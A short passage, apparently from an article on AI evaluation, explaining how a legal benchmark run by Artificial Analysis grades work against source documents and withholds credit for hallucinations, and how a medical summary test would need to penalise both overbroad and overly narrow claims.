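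Grading answers against their sources could give developers a reason to reduce exaggeration. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the company Harvey's legal test, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges check each piece of work against the documents supplied, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. If the judges treat an exaggerated reading of a contract as a hallucination, a model that exaggerates will lose marks. A similar test for medical summaries would need to explicitly count both broadened and narrowed claims as errors, or developers could do well on it by making every summary vague.
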